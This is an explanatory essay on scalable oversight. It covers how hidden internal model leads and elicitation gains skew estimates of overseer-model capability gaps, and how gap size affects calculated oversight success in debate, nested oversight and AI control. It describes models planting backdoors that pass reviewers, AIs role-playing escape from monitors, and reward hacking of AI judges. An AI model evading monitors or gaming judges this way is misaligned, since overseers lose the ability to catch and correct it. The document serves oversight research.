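# Undisclosed capability gaps between internal and released AI models, and what they mean for scalable oversight

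## What is the capability gap in AI oversight, and which parts of it can be hidden?

Scalable oversight is a set of methods that weaker supervisors, human or AI, use to judge or train stronger AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two slightly different uses of the term. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Some later theory takes the gap in ability between supervisor and system as an input, and the calculated chance that oversight works usually falls as that gap widens.

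Outsiders have trouble measuring that shortage. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and may run them with tools, permissions and amounts of computation that no customer gets. A university researcher who wants to know how far the strongest models are ahead of their supervisors can usually test only the released ones. How much this matters depends on which quantity is missing, and several are easy to confuse.

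### A weak reviewer and a strong programmer

Early experiments mostly gave human judges multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories they had not read. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied the same problem in code that an AI model writes and a person has to assess. A more recent version replaces the person with a second, weaker model. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, had six such models review patches (proposed changes to a program) by coding agents, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

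One of their examples comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent is asked to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. It adds a check that the value is one of (True, False) and writes a test. In Python, the integer 1 equals True, so the check lets 1 through and the fault remains. The patch fails the official test for this request, but the reviewer never sees that test. The reviewer has to answer accept, reject or uncertain on a patch that edits the right place and includes an explicit check and a new test.

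Weak reviewers easily miss the defects in patches like this one. Of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, 101 failed the official tests, and in 76 of those the agent had left something out. From the patch alone, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted all nine omissions in a first batch. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from an earlier generation than GPT-5.4, caught only 27%. When Guo and colleagues gave the reviewers the official test results, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 patches in a second batch correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 98% of the defects and rejected no good patches. So a weak reviewer can do well when it has a decisive check. New work usually has no official test, and the best automatic substitute the team built caught 76% of defects but also rejected 66% of the acceptable patches.

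In this arrangement the reviewer is the overseer and the coding agent is the overseen model. The oversight gap is the overseen model's capability minus the overseer's. The overseer could also be a person. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the field as concerned with AI systems whose capabilities may exceed those of "a human (or otherwise weak) evaluator".

### Why "capability" needs a stated scale

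Subtracting one capability from another only makes sense if both are measured on the same scale, and the coding study shows how easily that goes wrong. Guo and colleagues use "weak" to mean an earlier or smaller tier of model, and say they did not measure an ordering. Size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is a poor substitute for one. When the reviewers had organised but unchecked notes, the largest model with a known size, Qwen3-235B, caught 28% of the defects, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 70%.

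That comparison makes Llama look somewhat better than it is, because Llama also rejected 75% of the good patches, against 19% for Qwen3. Part of the difference comes from Llama's greater tendency to reject patches, rather than skill at finding bugs. Still, the gap of 227 billion parameters is almost no help in deciding which of the two should review code.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures models' general ability separately from their ability at particular oversight tasks. For general ability, it uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models. Elo ratings are fitted to wins and losses so that the difference between two ratings predicts which model wins. For each oversight task, the researchers fitted two more ratings per model, one for its performance as overseer and one for its performance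 as the system trying to evade the overseer. A gain in general ability changes these two ratings by different amounts, and the amounts vary by task. The researchers acknowledge that the Chatbot Arena ratings are imperfect and may partly reflect what people like to read.

A statement such as "the gap is 200 points" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale, whether that scale is general or specific to the task, and how each model was running when it was measured, which matters a good deal.

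### Models inside the company

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, but writers disagree about whether the term should cover models that are also on sale. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reserve it for systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes a model that the company sells but also uses to write its training code or evaluate its next model. They would call models available only to the developer "unreleased models" and treat them as a related but separate concern.

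The wider sense is more useful for oversight, because a released model working on the company's own code also needs supervision. But only unreleased models can create an internal lead, which is how much more capable a company's best internal model is than its best released model.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent, and lists recent models that appear to have been used internally before their release: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In cases like these, the lead of internal models over released ones shrinks on the day of release and widens again when the next model is good enough to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, complained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that companies develop models in secret and announce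 them only upon release, which would mean the public learns about a lead at about the time it closes.

The Apollo primer gives mainly economic reasons for a company to use a model internally before selling it, or instead of selling it. AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most expensive labour, and a model that can do part of their work may earn more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers. Competition is another reason to keep the model private. If Stix and colleagues are right that the first company to reach human-level AI could take most of the market, selling access to the best model would help rivals, and so would revealing information about it.

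The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it was thin in 2025, as the primer says. The best-known case is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before release. OpenAI reported spending those months on safety research, risk assessment and further development, so the delay does not show a company hoarding an advantage. The primer also cites one Anthropic employee who told a journalist, from memory and without any measurements, that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", half a year before ChatGPT came out.

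Even so, AI researchers seem to find the prediction credible. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some of them about it for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One described a company training a large model, keeping it internal, and selling cheaper, smaller models trained to imitate it (distillation). Interviewees also named factors that work against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Companies do sometimes disclose capabilities early. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it.

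### The same model, run differently

Even if a company released its best model and its internal lead fell to zero, outsiders might still be unable to reproduce the capability the company gets from it. Elicitation gain is the extra capability that comes from the same trained model through better prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or more computation at the time of use.

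OpenAI's code reviewer is a small, concrete example. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 reading only the changed lines with GPT-5 able to look through the whole code base and run programs. With the extra access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, without any retraining. Training specifically for review improved the results further.

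More computation is harder for an outsider to see than a new tool. Charnock and colleagues argue that it can amplify a model's effective capabilities well beyond what its training alone would suggest, so they want companies to disclose what share of their internal computation goes to internally deployed models. Stix and colleagues add that the internal version may have different safeguards. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are not available to the public. The same underlying model could look far stronger inside the company than outside on a task that the released version refuses. Stix and colleagues describe their comparison of internal and external versions as speculative because outsiders lack insight into both the models and the rules they run under.

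The three differences can vary independently. A company may have a large internal lead but no oversight gap if a second copy of its unreleased model reviews the first copy's work under the same conditions. It may have a wide oversight gap without any lead if a tired engineer reviews the output of a model that anyone can buy. A company with neither may still get a large elicitation gain from a model that everyone else runs on the default settings.

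### How wrong an outsider can be

An outsider who wants to estimate the oversight gap inside a company has to use released models as stand-ins, one for the overseen model and one for the overseer. She runs both as well as she can and subtracts the overseer's score, O, from the overseen model's score, M, so her estimate is M − O.

The real overseen model scores M plus two amounts that she cannot see: its lead over her stand-in, and whatever the company gets by running it better than she does. The real overseer scores O plus the same two amounts for the overseer. (Strictly, the internal lead is one figure for the whole company. For the overseer, the term means how far the actual overseer exceeds the released model that stands in for it.) Subtract her estimate from the real gap, and M and O drop out:

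error = (internal lead + elicitation gain of the overseen model) − (internal lead + elicitation gain of the overseer)

Two cases show how much depends on the second bracket. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. In the first case, the overseer is an internal model. In the second, it is a person without AI help, whose capability the outsider can measure as well as the company can.

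| | Overseen model | Internal model as overseer | Unaided human as overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from outside | 1500 | 1400 | 1400 |
| Hidden gains | 200 | 150 | 0 |
| Actual score | 1700 | 1550 | 1400 |
| Gap as outsiders estimate it | – | 100 | 100 |
| Actual gap | – | 150 | 300 |
| Error | – | 50 | 200 |

If the model under review has a hidden gain of 200 points and the internal model overseeing it has a hidden gain of 150, outsiders underestimate the capability gap by 50 points. If the overseer is an unaided person, they underestimate it by the full 200, because the overseer has no hidden gain to offset the model's. Outsiders will instead overestimate the gap if the company has secretly improved its overseer more than the model under review.

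OpenAI's review system comes close to the favourable case. Trębacz and colleagues write that an automatic reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company. The reviewer and the code-writing model are the same underlying model, so they expect the raw intelligence of both to rise in parallel. When an internal model that is ahead of released ones fills both roles, its lead raises the writer's and the reviewer's capability equally and doesn't widen the gap between them. Any remaining gap comes from how the company runs the two. The reviewer gets tools but can work with far less computation than the writer. They argue that this is often enough, because finding a fault takes less searching than writing a correct change.

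Their evidence is indirect and comes from the company. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by AI, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues interpret this to mean that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code, but they acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists. In a separate test, reducing the reviewer's computation hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code, which is more worrying for oversight than the reverse would be.

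Many arrangements look less favourable. AI control, a line of research on safeguards that should hold even against a model trying to defeat them, usually has a weaker, trusted model monitor a stronger, untrusted one. If the trusted model is an older one already on sale, its internal lead is zero, and the error includes the overseen model's full lead. Only the elicitation gains can offset each other. Outsiders learn very little from hearing that "a model" does the overseeing unless they also learn which model it is.

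Errors that cancel in the difference between two scores remain in the scores themselves. In the table, the outsider places the overseen model 200 points too low even where she misjudges the gap by only 50. This matters because, in the calculations of Engels and colleagues, the chance of successful oversight depends on where the two models sit on the scale as well as on the distance between them. Even a gap of zero does not make a reviewer reliable, because two copies of one model may share blind spots. Guo and colleagues raise this worry about agents that write their own tests, since an agent may leave out of the test whatever it forgot in the program.

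### Setting the number and checking it

Researchers need the oversight gap for two different jobs, and secrecy gets in the way of one far more than the other.

Setting the size of the gap means choosing a value for a theory or an experiment. Engels and colleagues did this when they calculated success rates for a gap of 400 points. They could have chosen 100 or 800, and they did not need to know whether any company has such a gap. The risk is that the chosen value is unlike any gap between systems in use, which would make the result correct but irrelevant to those systems.

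If a company states that its reviewer is 100 points behind the model it reviews, someone checking that figure has to obtain both models, run them the way the company does, and test them on the named scale. Published scores for released models are no substitute. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that external deployment produces signals outsiders can see, while internal deployment does not. An unreleased model lacks the thousands of customers who would notice if a released model were worse than its maker claims.

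Someone with access could, in principle, check the gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR was assessing whether AI agents could start operating without permission inside these companies, and did not set out to publish an oversight gap. It also let companies withdraw silently or redact non-public information about themselves, and it tried not to invite comparisons of their capabilities. Readers of the public report still had to rely on METR's account of the internal models.

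## How does the size of the gap change the calculated chance that oversight works?

Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of successful oversight in four small games. Their method shows where an undisclosed capability gain enters the calculation and how much it lowers that chance.

### From ratings to a probability

They treat oversight as a contest. The overseen model, which they call Houdini, tries to get something past the overseer, which they call the Guard, and each game ends with a win for one of them. The researchers had up to 14 language models play both roles. If E_G is the Guard's rating at the game and E_H is Houdini's, the overseer's chance of winning is

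p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, and they mean that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. An overseer rated 400 points above its opponent wins ten games in eleven, and one rated 400 points below wins one in eleven. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), a study of chess programs, gives win rates of about two games in three for a player 100 points ahead and about three in four for a player 200 points ahead.

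Engels and colleagues connect these game ratings to general ability with a sloping line that has a flat stretch at each end. If g is a model's general rating, its game rating is

- E_1 while g is below a threshold g_1;
- E_1 + α(g − g_1) while g is between g_1 and a higher threshold g_2;
- E_2 once g is above g_2.

A higher general rating improves skill at a game only between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, a small gain doesn't help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still cannot play chess. Above the upper threshold, there is no skill left to gain, so two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. Between the thresholds, each extra point of general rating adds α points of skill at the game. Most of the effect of secrecy on oversight depends on this slope, α.

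The researchers first tested the idea on a counting game in which players take turns raising a total by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings had all three stretches, with some scatter among the weaker models. For the oversight games, the researchers kept a flat stretch only where the data justified the extra parameter.

### Four games, four pairs of slopes

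In Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers and try to work out through discussion and voting which player is secretly their enemy. Both sides improved roughly linearly with general ability, and the villagers improved faster.

In the debate game, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the judge, who is the overseer, wins by picking the correct one. Judges won more often as their general ability rose, but debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected this from the adversarial format, presumably because when both debaters are more skilful, the correct answer also has a better advocate. The pattern was much the same on three of their four sets of questions. On the fourth, a set of yes/no questions, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as general ability rose.

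In the third game, Backdoor Code, the overseen model must alter a program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result on one input. A reviewer then decides whether the code contains a backdoor. The overseen model's curve is steep and the reviewer's is nearly flat, which is bad for safety. However, while more capable models produced working sabotaged programs more often, those programs were no more likely to get past the reviewer than working ones from weaker models. The overseen model's slope therefore seems to reflect programming competence more than stealth, and it could flatten once nearly every attempt works.

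Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that wants to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded. The researchers ran 50 of these for each pair of models. Monitors improved with general ability, while the would-be escapees stayed mostly constant. (In a post about the study, Engels and colleagues describe the escapees as improving slowly, with a messier fit.)

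### Crossing a wide gap in steps

Nested oversight is a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The chain works only if every step works, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps together. When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, their equation comes to

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

where n is the number of steps, D is the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and A is the overseer's advantage in game rating over an opponent of the same general ability.

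Adding a step makes every step easier, because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level, but it also adds another step that can fail. When A is very large, the best step size is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so a wider gap calls for more steps of roughly the same size. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when A is zero, and their numerical results suggest the same when A is negative, so a chain is useful only in games that already favour the overseer.

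For a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game, the calculated chance of success is 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Debate's figure is only 1.7 percentage points above chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Players who move at random almost never win the other three games. The post by Engels and colleagues gives a chance of success close to zero beyond a gap of about 1000 points, but this can only apply to those three games, because debate settles near 50% as the gap widens.

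All four figures are extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. Engels and colleagues reached 400 by extending the fitted lines, assuming that neither side reaches its upper plateau. The true chance is lower than calculated if overseers reach their plateau first, and higher if overseen models do.

### What an unseen gain does

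The effect of a hidden gain is easiest to see in the odds. Rearranging the formula for a single game gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (ln 10/400) × (E_G − E_H)

Suppose the overseen model is h points stronger in general ability than anyone outside the company believes. Its game rating is then higher by α_H × h, where α_H is the slope of its curve. The overseer's log-odds (the left-hand side) fall in proportion, which divides the overseer's odds by 10^(α_H × h/400). A hidden gain of 300 points divides the odds by 5.6 if the slope is 1 and by 32 if the slope is 2. If the curve is flat, the odds do not change.

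Not knowing how capable the debaters are therefore adds little error to the calculation for the debate game, whereas not knowing how capable the programmer is adds a lot in Backdoor Code. A single figure for the gap can also mislead even when it is correct. A 300-point increase in the debate gap hardly changes the calculated chance of success if the debaters have improved, but lowers it if the company has switched to a weaker judge.

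If the same unreleased model serves as both the overseer and the model being overseen, its hidden gains leave the chance of success unchanged only if the slopes for the two roles are equal. The reviewer does worse than outsiders would calculate with slopes like those in Backdoor Code, and the judge does better with slopes like those in debate.

In a chain of overseers, underestimating the gap can also lead to a poor plan. Suppose, for illustration, that both slopes are 1, the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal general rating, and the planner believes the final model is 600 points above the first overseer. The best plan is then three steps of 200 points, each with a 76.0% chance of success. If the final model is actually 300 points stronger, the last step is 500 points and its chance of success is only 36.0%.

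| Situation | Steps | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is 600, as believed | 200, 200, 200 | 43.9% |
| The gap is 900, but the planner believes 600 | 200, 200, 500 | 20.8% |
| The gap is 900, and the planner knows it | 180, 180, 180, 180, 180 | 28.9% |

In this example, the hidden gain lowers the calculated chance that oversight works by 23.1 percentage points. Disclosure would not recover 15.0 of those percentage points, because a model 900 points ahead is harder to oversee than one 600 points ahead, even when the overseers know the size of the gap. The other 8.1 percentage points, about a third of the loss, come from using a plan made for the wrong gap, which better information would have prevented.

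That third is lost only if whoever designs the chain doesn't know how strong the company's model is. This can happen when an outside researcher designs a scheme for companies to adopt, or when the company has not discovered what its own model can do. If the company designs the chain and knows its model's strength, it will use five steps and get 28.9%. Outsiders working from released models will still calculate 43.9%, so they will be overconfident, but the plan itself will be sound. Outsiders also could not rehearse the five-step plan, because it needs a trusted model 720 points above the first overseer and the strongest one they know of is only 600 points above.

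The calculated chance doesn't improve if the last overseer is also 300 points stronger than believed. The last step shrinks back to 200 points, but the step before it, in which a weaker trusted model had to check this overseer, grows to 500, so the product is still 20.8%. A chain that starts from a person or a released model has to cover the hidden gain somewhere, and using internal models as overseers only moves the difficult step earlier in the chain.

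A 300-point gain could come from giving an existing model more computation. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses a reference case in which a system makes many independent attempts at a task. Each tenfold increase in computation is then worth exactly 400 Elo points, because the best of ten attempts beats a single attempt ten times in eleven. At that rate, 300 points takes 5.6 times the computation, provided that the system can tell which attempt is best. These points come from a different contest and do not convert into Chatbot Arena points, so the figure gives only a rough sense of scale.

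A small drop in the overseer's success rate can also matter if the contest recurs. Engels and colleagues consider a series of contests in which one failure means permanent loss of control. An overseer that wins 99% of the time has an even chance of winning 69 in a row. At a slope of 1, a hidden gain of 300 points reduces its success rate to 94.6%, and it then has an even chance of winning only 12 or 13 in a row.

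### How well the assumptions hold up

Later studies test parts of this theory on other tasks and mostly newer models, without repeating the whole experiment. The general shape of the formula does fairly well. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, had ten models play 14,000 games of a four-player version of Mafia, in which a detective tells a villager who the mafioso is and the mafioso denies it. They could predict the results with

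logit(p) = v × (m − d)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds that the mafioso wins, m is its skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how sensitive the villager is to the difference between m and d. As in the Elo formula, the log-odds depend on a difference in skill. On combinations of models left out of the fit, the formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of always guessing 50%. Its errors were largest when it gave the mafioso a high chance of winning, which is the situation an overseer faces when the oversight gap is wide.

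The link from general ability to skill at the game looks much weaker. In the same games, Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, voted correctly as the villager 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, about what guessing would give, and ranked below Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger Mafia game of Engels and colleagues, villagers improved fairly steadily with general rating. The two studies used different rules and mostly different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who used the trend from the Mafia game to estimate Claude Sonnet 4's skill as an overseer would have badly overrated it.

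*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar result for debate. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic arguing about the answer. Two of the programming pairs had almost the same general gap, with the stronger model solving 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points more problems than its judge. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14.0 points in the first pair (7.3 with a simpler prompt) and by a statistically negligible 1.4 in the second. The pairs that benefited were those in which the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs and present this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, the gap that matters in debate is in skill at checking answers, and a hidden lead in general ability is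 only indirect evidence of that gap.

Making the gap central may even be a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using an AI judge's approval as the reward. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model started accepting wrong answers sooner, 3.5 times sooner in one of them. If only the gap mattered, that judge should have taken at least as long as the other to start accepting them. The extent to which the judges eventually accepted wrong answers tracked how good they had been at the start.

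I think this is less of a refutation than it looks, because a strong judge and a flat curve for the overseen model would produce the same pattern.

Wang used only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, whereas real oversight is supposed to work when the judge is smaller.

The results of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also do not consistently follow the size of the gap. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics in front of people and weaker AI models. Going by public leaderboards, the gap between debater and judge was widest for the people and the small open models and narrowest for the commercial models. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3%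 to 57.6%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. By design, about half the people started with a false belief about the topic, which left them much more room to improve, so the comparison does not show that wide gaps are harmless.

The slope also varies with the task and the method. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect another's errors. The ability gap between the two models had no detectable relationship with success on multiple-choice knowledge questions (a correlation of 0.12), but a stronger checker helped on open-ended trivia (0.63). In *FormalJudge* (2026), ordinary AI judges became less accurate at spotting deception as the agents they judged got larger. A method that used the judge only to extract individual facts, and left the logic to a mechanical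 solver, stayed above 90% accuracy for agents of every size tested. If that result holds outside its benchmark, designers can rely less on knowing the gap by choosing methods whose accuracy changes little with it.

However, a flat curve protects only against gains in general ability. Engels and colleagues told their models to act as adversaries rather than training them to, partly because outsiders cannot fine-tune many of the commercial ones. Training could make a model better at the game without making it more capable in general, which would raise E_H directly, whatever the slope. Something similar happened in Wang's experiments, where one judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy on them did not improve. Debaters trained hard against a particular judge might likewise be much better at winning than would be expected from their general rating.

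Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a chain assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may not. The product could therefore be too low or too high. If the three 76% steps in the example always succeeded or failed together, the whole chain would work 76% of the time instead of 43.9%. But if a model passed its check with a subtle flaw that made it a worse overseer at the next step, the product would overstate the chance that the chain works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related problem that, even within a single judgement, existing oversight schemes poorly handle uncertainties that are correlated across the parts of a task.

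The games are simple. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to people, and describing an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out. The rating scale is another limit, because an unreleased model has no public rating on Chatbot Arena. A company could run its own comparisons and publish a number, but ratings learned from different pools of players are not interchangeable, as *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* points out for chess programs. A privately measured lead of 300 points could be used in these equations only if the company had tied its scale to the public one, for instance by including released models in the same comparisons.

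## Which oversight schemes need the gap to be known?

The calculations of Engels and colleagues require a figure for the gap. One could object that this is a weakness of their method, and that a good theory of oversight should work however strong the overseen model is. Secrecy about the best models would then make forecasting harder without affecting the theory. The strength of this objection depends on the scheme, and it is strongest for debate.

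### How a weak judge can check a strong debater

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each debater states an answer to a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

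Their example of counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below about a billion. A judge working alone would have to test every number. In a debate, Alice must also say how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After thirty rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition and this one short test, the judge can catch a wrong total, provided that Bob knows the right counts.

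Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system gives it an answer with evidence to check, it can handle a larger class, NP. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length.

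The debaters in this theorem have unlimited computing power. The result holds even with the widest possible oversight gap, so nobody needs to measure the gap.

However, the theorem applies to debaters who never make mistakes, whereas the slopes that Engels and colleagues fitted describe models that make many. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The gap between the debaters also matters because, if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model on both sides. An internal lead then cancels out, as it does when one model both writes and reviews code. It does not cancel out if a company pits its newest model against an older, more trusted one.

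### Making honesty affordable

In the original debate scheme, an honest debater may have to carry out an exponentially long computation to find the lie, which no real model could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation.

In one of the simplest versions, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of a debater, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. If the reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

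So this theorem requires the honest debater to reach an absolute level of ability, but doesn't require the debaters to be evenly matched. The honest debater must be able to carry out the whole argument and accurately predict how people would judge each step. If a company's unreleased model is better at both than any model on sale, the theorem covers more of the company's work than an outsider would expect.

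However, the theorem covers only problems for which a person with enough time could have checked the full written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that very powerful systems may do computations for which no such argument of reasonable length exists. The size of the gap may therefore matter again, because the further ahead of people a model is, the more of its work could fall outside the theorem.

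People also disagree with each other, so a later version has Alice state the probability that a person would agree with a given step. If Bob objects, a sample of human raters settles the dispute. The number of ratings needed still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer changes with small shifts in human judgement. With the constants printed in the protocol and K equal to 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings. The constants are there to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so this is not an estimate of how many ratings a practical debate would need.

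### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate can fail even when the debaters are equally capable, if one of them breaks an easy question into hard pieces. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can only find out which by factoring the number, and no known method does that quickly. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

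*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains from his error only if she has the direction right. Suppose there is one false claim among those about the ten ranges, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice cannot find a claim on which he is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

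An honest Alice wins against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer all her own subquestions and her argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The protocol rejects a correct argument that is too delicate, which makes it less useful but no less safe. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

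An honest Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's reward whether or not her argument is stable, but he needs more computation than she does. The theorem allows him a circuit whose size is on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims in a round, d is the number of rounds, n is the length of the question and η is the margin of error. At every gate of this circuit, Bob may call on Alice's own abilities. The judge's capability does not appear in the expression, and neither does anyone's absolute level of ability. It only compares one debater's computation with the other's.

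Bob's effort can be much greater than Alice's, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as not too much greater. Going from two subclaims per round to four multiplies q × 2^(3q) by 128. To guarantee correct answers, η also has to shrink by a factor of ρ with each extra round. In one of their examples, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. There ρ is 4, so each extra round multiplies the bound by at least 16. These are worst-case bounds with unstated constants, so a real estimator may need far less effort.

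An outsider who learns that a company uses the same model for both debaters therefore still doesn't know whether the guarantee applies. She also needs to know how much computation each debater gets, which falls under elicitation gains. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover, which remove the need to match two debaters.

### A judge who makes mistakes, and training that may not settle

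The theorems give the judge a small task but mostly assume that the judge does it correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random disagreement between raters, but they list systematic error, where people are reliably wrong about some questions, as an open problem. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, debate is practically limited only by the debaters' abilities. Whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question, and one reason to doubt that they are is that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

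Outsiders may not be able to measure this threshold accurately without access to the unreleased model. They can test how often people misjudge simple statements, but they can't test people on the statements that the unreleased model would choose to show them. A stronger debater may be better at finding the statements that people get wrong.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues show that how much debate helps a weak judge can depend on the rules. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge who could not see the rest. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Without debate, a judge who saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time, and a judge who saw four did so 48.2% of the time. When the program arguing for a wrong digit had to commit to one in advance, debate raised these figures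 to 88.9% and 85.2%, shrinking the gap between the judges from 11.2 points to 3.7. When it did not have to commit, the figures were 74.4% and 59.7%, and the gap grew to 14.7 points. The experiment used debaters with more information than the judge as a substitute for debaters with greater ability, but the two advantages may have different effects.

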